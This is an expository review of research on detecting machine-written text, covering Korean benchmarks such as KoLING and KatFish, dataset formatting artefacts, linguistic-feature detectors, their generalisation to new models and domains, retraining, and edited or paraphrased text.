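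They also tested public detectors that had not been trained on these collections. One was a RoBERTa network trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions, which correctly identified fewer than half of the original machine-written abstracts. Giving a machine-written abstract the line breaks and spacing of a human one, without changing a word, reversed between 42% and 58% of this detector's correct verdicts, beyond the effect of a control edit. The verdicts of RADAR, a detector trained in competition with a paraphrasing program, barely changed.

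Some surface differences between human and machine text are real. In two collections of computer science and physics abstracts, the four formatting features performed close to chance, but all 27 features together reached a macro-F1 of about 0.94. Most of that score came from average word length, which cleaning the files would not change and which Voznyuk and Grabovoy count as a real difference in style.

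This kind of accident can affect comma features too. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that human texts in the COLING dataset commonly have a space before a comma, probably because of earlier processing. A program that counts these spaces would score well on that dataset but be useless on a student's essay.

Human and machine-written social media posts can still differ in surface features after a researcher matches their content. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 human posts about disasters and had a model write a new post from the facts in each one. Seven surface features, including hashtags, links, punctuation and length, still separated the originals from the machine versions with an AUROC of 0.784. A classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations reached only 0.733 on the same comparison, and 0.594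 after they neutralised the surface differences they had found.

Problems of this kind seem to be common. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), a review that Voznyuk and Grabovoy also co-wrote, every dataset examined from contests and research papers failed at least one quality check.

### How KoLING controls length and punctuation

Kim and Lee built KoLING because they thought that KatFish, the benchmark behind KatFishNet, made detection too easy. KatFish's human and machine texts differ in length and comma use, there are over three times as many machine texts as human ones, and few of them form pairs. KoLING has three kinds of text:

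- **Human texts** are school essays, abstracts of computer science papers and newspaper editorials. The essays cover five types of writing, from stories to arguments, and the abstracts come from KatFish.
- **AI-edited texts** are human texts that a model has revised. It either proofread the text, polished its sentences or paraphrased it completely.
- **AI-generated texts** are new texts based on what the human author had to work from. For an essay, the model received the question, the reading passage and the pupil's school year. For an abstract it received the body of the paper, and for an editorial only the title.

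The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Solar Pro 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Small. Kim and Lee asked each one to match the length of the human text. For abstracts and editorials, they also required the plain sentence ending *-da*, which Korean writers use in formal prose, because the polite ending would have made the generated text immediately recognizable.

Instructions alone didn't remove the differences, so Kim and Lee adjusted the punctuation to match its distribution in the corresponding human texts, then discarded texts at random until the classes had similar lengths. The resulting dataset has 50,902 instances, counting a text once for each task that uses it. The three tasks are to separate human from edited text, human from generated text, and all three classes from one another.

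The detectors that needed training were trained on Claude's texts and tested on texts from all five models. Training KatFishNet on texts from GPT-4o or Qwen instead changed its overall average by less than a point.

Discarding texts made some of the test sets very small. The test set for separating human from generated abstracts has 79 texts, and the published percentages fit only if 15 of them are human. The same calculation gives 30 human texts in the corresponding test set for editorials.

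### KatFishNet on cleaner data

KatFishNet averages 63.8 on KoLING, compared with 80.6 on its own benchmark, KatFish. Kim and Lee ran only its comma features on KoLING, which were its best group on KatFish. Half of the KoLING average comes from AI-edited text, which KatFish doesn't include. On generated text alone, KatFishNet scores 72.9 on KoLING, so the drop from KatFish is about 8 points instead of 17.

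The genres differ as well, since KatFish has poems where KoLING has editorials. Kim and Lee therefore ran a more direct check, in which they kept KatFish's own texts but selected subsets with similar lengths and comma counts:

| KatFishNet's AUROC | KatFish | KatFish, matched | KoLING, generated | KoLING, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 95.6 | 81.3 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Abstracts | 74.0 | 64.9 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
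| Poems | 72.1 | 56.8 | – | – |
| Editorials | – | – | 91.9 | 52.9 |
| Average | 80.6 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 54.6 |

The matched column gives the best estimate of how much of KatFishNet's score came from text length and the number of commas. Guessing scores 50, so KatFishNet was 30.6 points better than guessing before matching and 17.7 points better after, which means it lost about two-fifths of its advantage. Kim and Lee regard this as a trend rather than a precise figure, because few texts survive the matching. The score of Binoculars, which doesn't count commas, fell by only about 4 points.

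The 91.9 on editorials is surprising for a comma detector, because the commas had been normalised. One possible reason is that average segment length, one of KatFishNet's five comma measures, also depends on sentence length. With one comma, a 40-morpheme sentence has segments averaging 20 morphemes, and a 20-morpheme sentence has segments averaging 10. If journalists and models write sentences of different lengths, the measure can tell them apart even when they use the same number of commas.

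### KoLingProbe's five levels

Kim and Lee also built a detector, KoLingProbe, with features that go well beyond commas. It has 47 of them, in five groups that follow the traditional levels of linguistics:

| Level | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phonology (sounds) | 12 | Words spelled differently from how they sound; share of syllables ending in a consonant |
| Morphology (word structure) | 11 | Spaces before bound nouns and auxiliary verbs; variety of particles and verb endings |
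| Syntax (sentence structure) | 9 | KatFishNet's five comma measures; variation in sentence length |
| Semantics (meaning) | 9 | How strongly nouns and verbs go together; share of rare words |
| Pragmatics (use in context) | 6 | Levels of politeness; hedges; formal linking words |

The phonological features partly pick up spelling mistakes. In Kim and Lee's example, a person writes 성공율 for "success rate", and GPT-4o corrects it to the standard 성공률. The syllables 율 and 률 are easy to confuse because the right one depends on the sound before it.

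The semantic features use a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words occur together more often than chance would predict:

PMI = log [ P(noun and verb together) / (P(noun) × P(verb)) ]

If a noun appears in 1% of noun–verb pairs and a verb in 2%, chance would put them together in 0.02% of pairs. If they occur together in 0.2%, ten times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10. Kim and Lee computed PMI values from Korean Wikipedia. They found that people tend to prefer idiomatic combinations, while models more often choose generic ones.

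Each level has its own logistic regression, which sees only that level's features and outputs a probability. A further logistic regression takes the five probabilities as its features. Suppose the levels give these probabilities for a text, with all numbers invented:

| Level | Probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonology | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Morphology | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| Syntax | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
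| Semantics | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Pragmatics | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 5.25. Adding the constant of −4 gives a total of 1.25, and the final probability is about 0.78. A user can see that morphology raised the score most, then look at that level's weights to find out why.

If the combining step were trained on the five regressions' probabilities for their own training texts, it would give those probabilities too much weight. Kim and Lee therefore split the training data into five parts and computed the probabilities for each part with regressions trained on the other four.

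### What KoLingProbe achieves

KoLingProbe has the highest average AUROC in Kim and Lee's main comparison, at 88.3 on generated text and 74.0 on edited text. The next best detector, the logistic regression on a frozen neural network that also did well on KatFish, averages 84.7 and 72.1. On KatFish, matching lengths and commas lowers KoLingProbe's score by about 6 points, less than half of KatFishNet's drop.

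KoLingProbe's advantage is less consistent at a 1% false positive rate. On generated text, the detectors caught these shares at that setting:

| Detector | Essays | Abstracts | Editorials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoLingProbe | 22.8% | 47.6% | 98.5% | 56.3% |
| Logistic regression on the frozen network | 35.9% | 28.0% | 65.6% | 43.2% |
| Binoculars | 38.2% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 28.1% |

On essays, by far the largest test set, KoLingProbe catches fewer machine texts than either alternative. Its high average depends on the editorials and abstracts, which include too few human texts to set a 1% false positive rate reliably. With only 30 human editorials, the threshold has to lie above all 30 scores. A new human editorial of the same kind would score higher than all 30 about once in 31 times, so the expected false positive rate is around 3%. For abstracts, with 15 human texts, it is around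 6%.

KoLingProbe detects only 10.1% of edited texts at this setting, and none of the edited editorials. More thorough editing is easier to detect. On essays, AUROC rises from 79.3 for proofreading to 86.7 for polishing and 89.7 for paraphrasing.

In the three-way task, KoLingProbe has an average macro-F1 of 0.569, and the next best detector has 0.468. A school that allowed proofreading but banned generated essays would need to make this distinction. On essays, KoLingProbe scores 0.578.

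Morphology is the strongest level in every genre. By itself it averages 77.8 over the generated and edited tasks, compared with 81.1 for all five levels together and 60.5 to 65.6 for each of the other four. How often a writer puts a space before bound nouns is among the most informative single features. Spacing therefore matters more here than in KatFishNet, where commas contributed most to detection.

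KoLING still compares models with schoolchildren, because its human essays also come from elementary, middle and high school pupils. Matching the essays by length doesn't correct for how children use spacing. The editorials are a useful check because professional journalists wrote the human ones. Morphology alone reaches 95.6 on the generated editorials, so weak spelling and spacing can't be the whole explanation. But the detector may have learned some of the house style of the newspapers in this dataset.

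### The typing-error test

Kim and Lee separately compared KoLingProbe with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network that they fine-tuned on each task. The network did better on clean essays, with an AUROC of 99.5 against KoLingProbe's 91.2 on generated text and 96.8 against 85.1 on edited text.

They then used a program to add errors to the generated essays. It swapped similar consonants, inserted or deleted spaces at random, and introduced spelling mistakes like 성공율. Once the error rate passed 3%, XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy on these essays fell to near chance. KoLingProbe declined more slowly and outperformed XLM-RoBERTa once the rate reached about 4%.

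Kim and Lee credit KoLingProbe's separate levels, arguing that errors which disturb one level can't spread to the others. To test this, they trained a single logistic regression on all 47 features at once. The table gives AUROC on essays:

| Error rate | Generated: five levels | Generated: one regression | Edited: five levels | Edited: one regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 93.1 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
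| 1% | 87.3 | 89.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| 3% | 81.0 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 75.1 |
| 5% | 75.5 | 69.1 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| 10% | 68.8 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 46.7 |

The separate levels help on generated text with many errors, but the single regression is better on edited text at every error rate. The design therefore helps in fewer cases than Kim and Lee suggest.

They conclude from the collapse in the network's performance that fine-tuned detectors are hard to use in practice, since real writing is full of typing errors. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because they added errors only to the machine texts, as someone might do to disguise a model's essay. In ordinary use, people's essays would have extra mistakes too, and both sets of scores might move in the same direction. Shill and Nandi (2026) found in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that apparent changes in a detector's performance can disappear or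 reverse when human texts are altered in the same way.

All the detectors were also trained only on clean text. Adding some errors to XLM-RoBERTa's training essays might make it much less fragile, and would be easy to try. Kim and Lee tested only these small character-level changes and left stronger, meaning-preserving attacks for later work.

### Should a benchmark normalise punctuation?

Unlike the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts, the extra commas in KatFish come from the models' own writing, not from how Park and colleagues handled files. Kim and Lee call these commas a shortcut, but a teacher who receives an unedited essay from one of those models will see them too, so it would be odd to forbid the detector from using them.

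Evening out the punctuation also produces texts that no model wrote. A detector's score on these texts measures how well it works without one kind of evidence, and probably underestimates how well it would work on a model's reply pasted straight into a document. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) normalised punctuation and also removed links and emojis from its human texts so that detectors couldn't rely on obvious cues. But people do put emojis in product reviews, so removing them makes the human texts less realistic.

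There are still good reasons to normalise. Researchers use commas much more often in their abstracts than pupils do in their essays, so part of KatFish's comma gap comes from the choice of human writers. Companies can also change a model's punctuation within a year, as they did with em dashes in English, and a user can delete commas in a minute. A detector that fails without commas will therefore not keep its high score.

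The English experiments suggest that normalising the text often lowers detection scores only slightly. In seven of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, it reduced the macro-F1 of their surface features by less than 0.03, even though it replaced em dashes and curly quotation marks as well as line breaks. It mattered only for the arXiv abstracts, where the difference came mainly from the files.

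A benchmark should always remove whitespace left over from file conversion, because it carries no information about the writer. It should also report results both with and without normalising punctuation. KatFishNet's 95.6 on essays is a fair estimate of how well it distinguishes unedited output from the models in KatFish from writing by schoolchildren. The 81.3 on matched essays is a better guide to its performance if the models' use of commas changes or someone removes the extra commas.

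### A Russian corpus in which the source reveals the answer

Matching length and punctuation doesn't help if the human and machine texts differ in some other way. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, collected 803 Russian texts written by humans before 2022 and 1,079 written by four recent models. The human texts included news, science, fiction, translations and web marketing. A classifier using length alone did no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.44.

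A logistic regression on 22 style features reached a median AUROC of 0.997 over 13 test splits. But a classifier that received only the name of each text's source reached 1.000. No source in the corpus supplied both human and machine texts, so the name of the website or model was enough to classify a text. The regression may therefore be partly detecting the style of particular websites rather than human writing in general.

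The source classifier would be useless in practice because it labelled human texts from unfamiliar sources as machine-written, with a median false positive rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.5. Its AUROC was still perfect because the machine texts scored even higher. A fair test would need human and machine texts from the same website or class of students, which is also where people use detectors.

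Errors in collecting the texts also left repeated sentences in some of the human texts. Even after Kirichenko had repaired the extraction, more than 10% of the sentences were repeats in 17 of the human texts and in none of the machine texts. Faulty extraction caused the repetition in most of the 17. Kirichenko then lengthened 60 test texts by duplicating some of their sentences. Several versions of the classifier labelled each text, and 109 of the 464 labels changed, all from "machine" to "human". The classifier had apparently learned to associate repetition with human writing.

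In the most striking case, removing the bold markup from an article by the model Nemotron lowered the estimated probability of machine authorship from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six classifiers that could judge it. The cleaned article's 14,485 characters did not change. The preparation program used bold type to recognise headings. Without the markup, it moved some headings into the main prose and counted zero bold passages instead of 76.

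Such reversals were rare. Across the 60 test texts, changing the formatting marks flipped about 2% of verdicts, and replacing em dashes flipped none. But this one article shows that the program that prepares a text is part of the detector, and that updating that program can change a verdict.

Kirichenko's main experiment varied the instructions while keeping the model and topic the same. Each model wrote on 45 topics, twice from a neutral brief and twice from a brief to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Texts from the second brief scored as less machine-like on a fixed style index, the trained classifier and a likelihood score, but as slightly more machine-like when a language model judged them.

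The style index shows why the measures can disagree. The instruction to sound human lowered the index by 3.4 points out of 100 through formatting, such as headings and lists, but raised it by 1.7 points through the other style features. A detector that ignored formatting would therefore have scored the text as more machine-like with the instruction than without it. These effects are small, though, and Kirichenko specified three of the four measures only after seeing the style index result.

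## Do the features still work on new models and new kinds of text?

El Attar and colleagues tested a detector with 284 linguistic features on four new kinds of text by two new models. Its overall macro-F1 was 0.811, slightly below the 0.832 it reached on familiar material, but its scores on the new text ranged from 0.99 for news articles to 0.44 for summaries of conversations.

Most of the detector's success came from three measures of vocabulary. Word classes helped a little, and features describing word forms made the detector worse. Machine text has a richer vocabulary than human text in some comparisons and a poorer one in others, which is a problem for the vocabulary measures.

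### Thirty models and ten kinds of text

El Attar and colleagues started from MAGE, a benchmark of English text in ten domains, including news, Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, short stories and scientific writing. They added three newer models to MAGE's 27, for a total of 30 from seven families, including OpenAI, LLaMA and OPT. For each machine text, a model continued a human text from its first 30 words.

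The 284 features fall into 11 groups. The largest has 77 psycholinguistic features, such as how concrete the words are and how early in life people learn them. Another 58 describe word forms (such as tense and number), 47 describe grammatical relations, 18 describe parts of speech, and only three measure lexical richness. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted feature values much as logistic regression does.

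| Missing from the training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.832 |
| One domain | 0.800 |
| One model family | 0.624 |
| One domain and one model family | 0.602 |
| Four extra domains, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.811 |

The second, third and fourth rows are averages over 10, 7 and 70 separate detectors.

### Why the averages mislead

The make-up of the test sets probably explains most of why unseen model families look much harder than unseen domains. The test set for one family contains all the human texts but only that family's machine texts. For a single pair of domain and family, the published totals work out to about 2,870 human texts and 440 machine texts.

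In these pair tests, the detector classified 68.9% of all texts correctly, and its average accuracy over the two classes was 80.8%. It must therefore have caught nearly all the machine texts and flagged about a third of the human ones. A third of the 2,870 human texts is far more than all 440 machine texts, so most of the flagged texts were human, which makes the F1 for the machine class low. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same error rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.80, as in the tests that held out only a domain.

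The figure of 0.602 therefore makes text from new model families look harder to detect than it is. But a detector that flags a third of human texts is unfit for use, whatever its F1. The detector still ranked the texts well, so a better threshold would remove many of the errors, but choosing one requires human texts of the new kind.

Macro-F1 also varies widely between pairs, from 0.335 for EleutherAI's models on encyclopaedic passages to 0.872 for OPT's models on scientific writing. It varies more by kind of text than by model family here, with averages ranging from 0.433 to 0.811 across domains and from 0.510 to 0.683 across families.

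The test on GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol was easier because the detector had trained on all ten domains and all seven families, including older OpenAI models. Its combined score of 0.811 also pools four very different results:

| Kind of text | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Medical texts (PubMed) | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 0.488 | 0.443 |
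| All four together | 0.828 | 0.780 |

The newer model is harder to detect in every domain except news. The first row may encourage a newspaper, but detection on short summaries is only about as accurate as chance.

### Vocabulary does most of the work

To find out which features mattered, El Attar and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the detector. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, for the groups that mattered most on either test:

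| Group removed | Number of features | Familiar data | New domains and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | 3 | −14.3 | −23.6 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Information (entropy, compressibility) | 2 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 47 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Psycholinguistic | 77 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| Word forms | 58 | −0.1 | +2.9 |

On the new texts, the detector scored 0.894 using only its three lexical-richness measures. Adding the other 281 features lowered the score to 0.811, apparently because they reflected patterns in the training domains that did not hold in the new texts.

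This result counts against grammatical features, but the test covers only simple ones. The part-of-speech group contains the share of each word class and one diversity score. It has no part-of-speech n-grams, and it counts commas only together with other punctuation. Removing a group also measures only what that group adds to the rest. The word-form features include counts such as singular pronouns, so much of the information about word classes remains after the part-of-speech group is removed.

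Even the lexical-richness group uses some part-of-speech information. One of its three measures is lexical density, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and a program needs a part-of-speech tagger to compute it. In "The old dog slept, and the cat watched", five of the eight words are of these kinds, so the density is 5/8.

The second measure is the type-token ratio, or the share of distinct words. The third counts the words in a text that occur only once in the whole collection of texts under test, so a teacher with a single essay can't compute it. The count also depends on the collection's size, since a rare word is more likely to turn up again among 60,000 texts than among 600. El Attar and colleagues removed features only in whole groups, so the score of 0.894 may depend heavily on this third measure.

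All the texts are also in English, and many of the 30 models are old and small. The continuation prompt is unlike ordinary chatbot use, since few people who ask for an essay would supply the opening. In El Attar and colleagues' printed example, the model's Yelp review still includes the 30 human words at the start, so part of each "machine" text may be human.

### A detector that relied on paragraph breaks

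Pudasaini and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which a detector trained on one benchmark had to judge another. They used data from the PAN 2025 contest and from a contest at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference. For each benchmark they cut their 38 features to the best 30 and trained four classifiers. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the machine class, on a scale of 0 to 100:

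| Trained on | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 95.5–97.3 | 67.2–76.6 |
| COLING | 78.1–82.8 | 75.5–80.3 |

The F1 scores on COLING make the detectors look better than they are. About 63% of the test texts are machine-written, so a program that labelled every text "machine" would get an F1 of 77. The best COLING-trained detector came close to doing that. Among the 10,000 test texts, it labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones (74%) as machine-written. The reported F1 barely reflects these errors because it covers only the machine class. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of both classes, is about 61 from the same counts.

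Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to examine what the detectors had learned. This method divides a detector's score for a text among the features, giving each one the average change in the score when its value is added to the feature values the detector already has. The most important feature in the PAN detector was the diversity of parts of speech. In the COLING detector, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text.

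Paragraph count has little to do with language. The human texts that the COLING detector classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one. A person could therefore make their own essay look more machine-written to the detector by pasting it into a form that strips out line breaks. Short texts were also a problem. The most common length among the wrongly flagged human texts was 34 words, which is too short for most of these features to be reliable.

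Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the best detector from each benchmark on three models released after both datasets were built. The PAN detector missed 23.3% of texts by GPT-5.2 but less than 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING detector missed 18.4% of Gemini's texts and about 3.5% of the others. The test included no human texts, so a detector could get a perfect score by labeling everything machine-written, and the COLING detector came close to doing that.

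Averaging several classifiers seemed to help. On a third dataset, the average of four PAN-trained classifiers had an F1 of 94.6, compared with 64.0 for the one of the four that did best on PAN. Pudasaini and colleagues don't give the other three classifiers' scores on this dataset, so those three may simply have been better on it.

### Do grammatical shifts predict failure?

SHAP can identify the features that a detector relies on, but it can't predict where the detector will fail. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth looked for a way to predict these failures by measuring how the test texts differed from the training texts on 80 linguistic features. Their detectors were fine-tuned neural networks that didn't take these features as input.

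Xia and colleagues measured how much the gap between human and machine texts on each feature shifted from the training texts to the test texts. For example, if past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in human training texts and 3% in machine ones, the gap is 3 points. If the gap in the test texts is only 1 point, the shift is 2 points. They computed these shifts across seven models, four domains and six styles of prompt, then correlated each feature's shift with the detectors' accuracy.

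The detectors were nearly perfect on texts like those they were trained on. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training texts or only the test texts came from a prompt with three human examples. Accuracy fell most when the domain changed. Detectors trained on research abstracts were sometimes only 57% accurate on news articles.

For transfer between models, accuracy correlated most strongly with past-tense verbs for one network (0.416) and with the pronoun "it" for the other (0.385). These correlations are modest, as 0.416 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Correlations were much stronger in some narrower cases. For reviews written by Llama, shifts in the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy across prompts.

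With 80 features and many settings, some correlations will be high by chance. After the strictest correction for this, 15 features remained significant for one network and 28 for the other in transfer between models. None remained for transfer between domains, where accuracy fell furthest, so no one has yet found a grammatical feature that reliably predicts those drops.

The method may also miss some real effects. The shift from abstracts to news is the reverse of the shift from news to abstracts, so if a detector fails equally badly in both directions, the two cases cancel out and the correlation is near zero. A correlation also can't show that the change in tense or pronouns caused the failure, because abstracts and news differ in many other ways.

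### Is machine vocabulary richer or poorer?

Lexical richness did best in El Attar and colleagues' tests, so it matters whether machine texts consistently have a richer or a poorer vocabulary than human ones. If their vocabulary is richer in the training data but poorer in the texts the detector later checks, the detector will treat a rich vocabulary as evidence of machine writing when it is evidence of human writing. The same can happen with em dashes.

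Most earlier research found machine text poorer. In their survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Terčon and Dobrovoljc found only two exceptions among the studies they reviewed. But Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found the opposite on all six of their measures. They gave the same essay question to 240 people and four ChatGPT models. One measure is the average number of distinct words in a stretch of 50, which corrects for length:

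| Writer | Distinct words per 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight groups of people | 38.3–38.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 |

The human groups ranged from high-school graduates to people with doctorates, and half were not native speakers of English. Neither education nor first language made a measurable difference. A classifier using four measures that don't depend on length labelled 70 of 72 test essays correctly.

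The newer models are further from the human writers, so some of the earlier findings may be due to the use of older models. That can't explain all of the findings, because GPT-3.5 also used a richer vocabulary than any human group here. The choice of human writers probably matters too. Kendro and colleagues note that they paid a flat rate for each essay, so some writers may have hurried. An article that a journalist had revised would be a harder comparison.

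In the three benchmarks that Pudasaini and colleagues examined, machine text has a higher share of distinct words than human text on PAN (0.590 against 0.555), a lower share on COLING (0.608 against 0.626) and the same share on Ghostbuster (0.494). The share falls as a text gets longer, and the human texts are longer on average in all three, so length could explain some of the gap on PAN. On Ghostbuster, machine text would probably have the lower share if the lengths were equal.

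The result can also reverse depending on whether a study measures single texts or whole collections. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that individual machine texts consistently have a higher share of distinct words than human texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a lower share for machine text over whole collections of about eight million words. Both can be true if machine texts have more words in common with each other than human texts do. Suppose two student essays use 100 distinct words each, with 40 in common, and two machine essays of the same length use 120 each, with 100 in common. Each machine essay is more varied than either student essay, but the student essays together use 160 distinct words and the machine essays only 140.

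Human writing is changing too. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that the average share of distinct words in essays for an online course fell from 0.617 before ChatGPT to 0.577 at least a year after its release. Students using ChatGPT are a likely cause, although longer answers would also lower the share. If ChatGPT did cause the fall, it made the essays' vocabulary less varied, the opposite of what we would expect from Kendro and colleagues' results.

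Vocabulary is therefore a good place to look for differences, but each developer has to check whether human or machine text scores higher for the people and models they are studying. El Attar and colleagues' detector still did well on new domains with the same weights, so the direction of the difference must have been fairly consistent in their data. However, their human and machine texts began with the same words, which made the subjects more alike than they would be in ordinary use. They also used the share of distinct words without correcting for length, so some of the signal may come from differences in length.

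### What retraining can repair

The obvious way to handle a new model is to retrain the detector on its texts. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested how well this works in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on text from different selections of these versions and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

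A detector trained on the version being tested and all earlier ones from the same company caught a median of 99.3% of the rewrites. Once examples of a new model's writing exist, retraining can therefore restore detection almost completely.

Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. The other two were GPT-5, where they caught 26.6% of rewrites, and Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in 2026, where they caught 3.8%. Because detection rates drop suddenly, a detector retrained on a fixed schedule could miss almost all of a new model's text for months.

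The same collapse occurred with a simple detector based on word frequencies, so it isn't limited to neural networks. The cause seems to be a change in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the more word frequencies differed between two versions, the worse detectors tended to transfer between them (a correlation of −0.85). A developer could compare word frequencies on the day a model comes out, using only a sample of its text, to decide whether the detector needs attention.

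Retraining on the newest models alone would create another gap. Detectors trained on each of the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and people still submit text from older models. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore compared ways of covering all 23 versions at once:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
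| The same 23 with a stricter joint threshold | about 1% | about 17% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Each of the 23 separate detectors used to cover every version adds a few false accusations against human authors. The single detector avoids this but misses a third of the rewrites by one unusual model, even though its training data included that model's writing. Training it on many more texts didn't help.

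Linear detectors built on linguistic features face a similar conflict. El Attar and colleagues trained one on Reddit arguments from all 30 models, and it caught only 26% of newer replies by GPT, Llama and Mistral models. When they trained it on OpenAI and LLaMA texts alone and left Mistral out of the test, it caught 90%. Leaving out Mistral can't account for the difference, since the first detector would have caught at most 39% of the other replies even if it had missed every Mistral text. Training on the extra models made the detector worse, probably because models differ from people in different ways, as old and new ones do in their use of em dashes.

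Commercial developers retrain their detectors on large collections of text, but the detectors still fall behind new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram, a leading commercial detector, had near-perfect results on older models but flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts in tests after that model's release. The paper proposes a detector that keeps adapting to the unlabelled texts it receives. This can work when many of those texts come from the same new model, but it wouldn't help a teacher with one suspicious essay.

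Human-written training texts are harder to update than model-written ones. A developer can generate thousands of texts with a new model in an afternoon, but anyone who collects new human texts has to make sure that the writers didn't use a model. Human texts from before 2022 are easy to verify but increasingly out of date, because human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained an established word-frequency method on research abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The method estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences.

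## What happens when the text is paraphrased, edited or disguised?

In the largest study, linguistic features distinguished model-generated text from human text edited by a model with an AUROC of 0.98. They were much worse at distinguishing the edited text from unedited human writing, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Paraphrasing machine text sometimes lowers a detector's score by only a point or two, but it can also remove most of the detector's ability to recognize the text. Some of the smallest drops come from tests in which the paraphrasing probably didn't change the most important features. Training a language model to prefer human writing can reduce detection more. It lowered one feature-based detector's macro-F1 from 0.94 to 0.69 on news, though only from 0.96 to 0.95 on research abstracts.

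### Four kinds of mixed text

People and models can share the work of writing in several ways, and each should leave different traces. These examples are invented:

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A model edits human text | We looked at the plan and its just too expensive. | We looked at the plan, and it is simply too expensive. |
| A model rewrites machine text | The committee reviewed the plan, highlighting its considerable cost. | After a review of the plan, the committee emphasised its substantial cost. |
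| A person edits machine text | The committee reviewed the plan, highlighting its considerable cost. | The committee reviewed the plan and we all thought it cost too much. |
| Someone hides a machine text's origin | The committee reviewed the plan, highlighting its considerable cost. | The committee read the plan. It costs too much. |

When a model edits human text, it will probably change the spelling, punctuation and individual words most. A light edit should leave the pronouns, the order of ideas and the sentence length unchanged. When a model rewrites machine text, the phrasing changes, and an overused construction, such as a clause with "highlighting", may disappear. But a model still chooses the words, so broad patterns such as a preference for nouns over pronouns should remain.

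A person who edits machine text usually changes some sentences and leaves the rest. If they rewrite a quarter of the sentences, the comma rate should move about a quarter of the way towards the rate in their own writing. Someone who wants to hide the origin will change whatever they think gives the text away, and the features they don't know about should change less. But changing one feature can also change another. For example, splitting a sentence to remove a comma also shortens the average sentence.

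### When a model edits human text

Shan and colleagues collected 4,998 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, research abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and used eight open models to generate another 39,916 texts. Three of the models then edited 980 of the human texts. Each model edited every text according to 31 instructions, such as fixing the grammar or adding humour, at three requested strengths, which produced 273,420 edited texts.

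The detector is a logistic regression on 14 features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Share of distinct words (lexical diversity); share of content words (lexical density); share of words longer than six letters |
| Word frequencies | Entropy; burstiness |
| Characters | Shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks |
| Length and structure | Number of words; number of sentences; words per sentence; depth of grammatical nesting |
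| Readability | Gunning fog and Linsear Write, two formulas based on sentence length and hard words |

Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is word w's share of the text. In "The old dog slept, and the cat watched", ignoring the comma, "the" has a share of 2/8 and the other six words have 1/8 each, so H is 2.75 bits. Eight different words would give 3 bits. Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their mean, so it rises when a few words make up most of the text.

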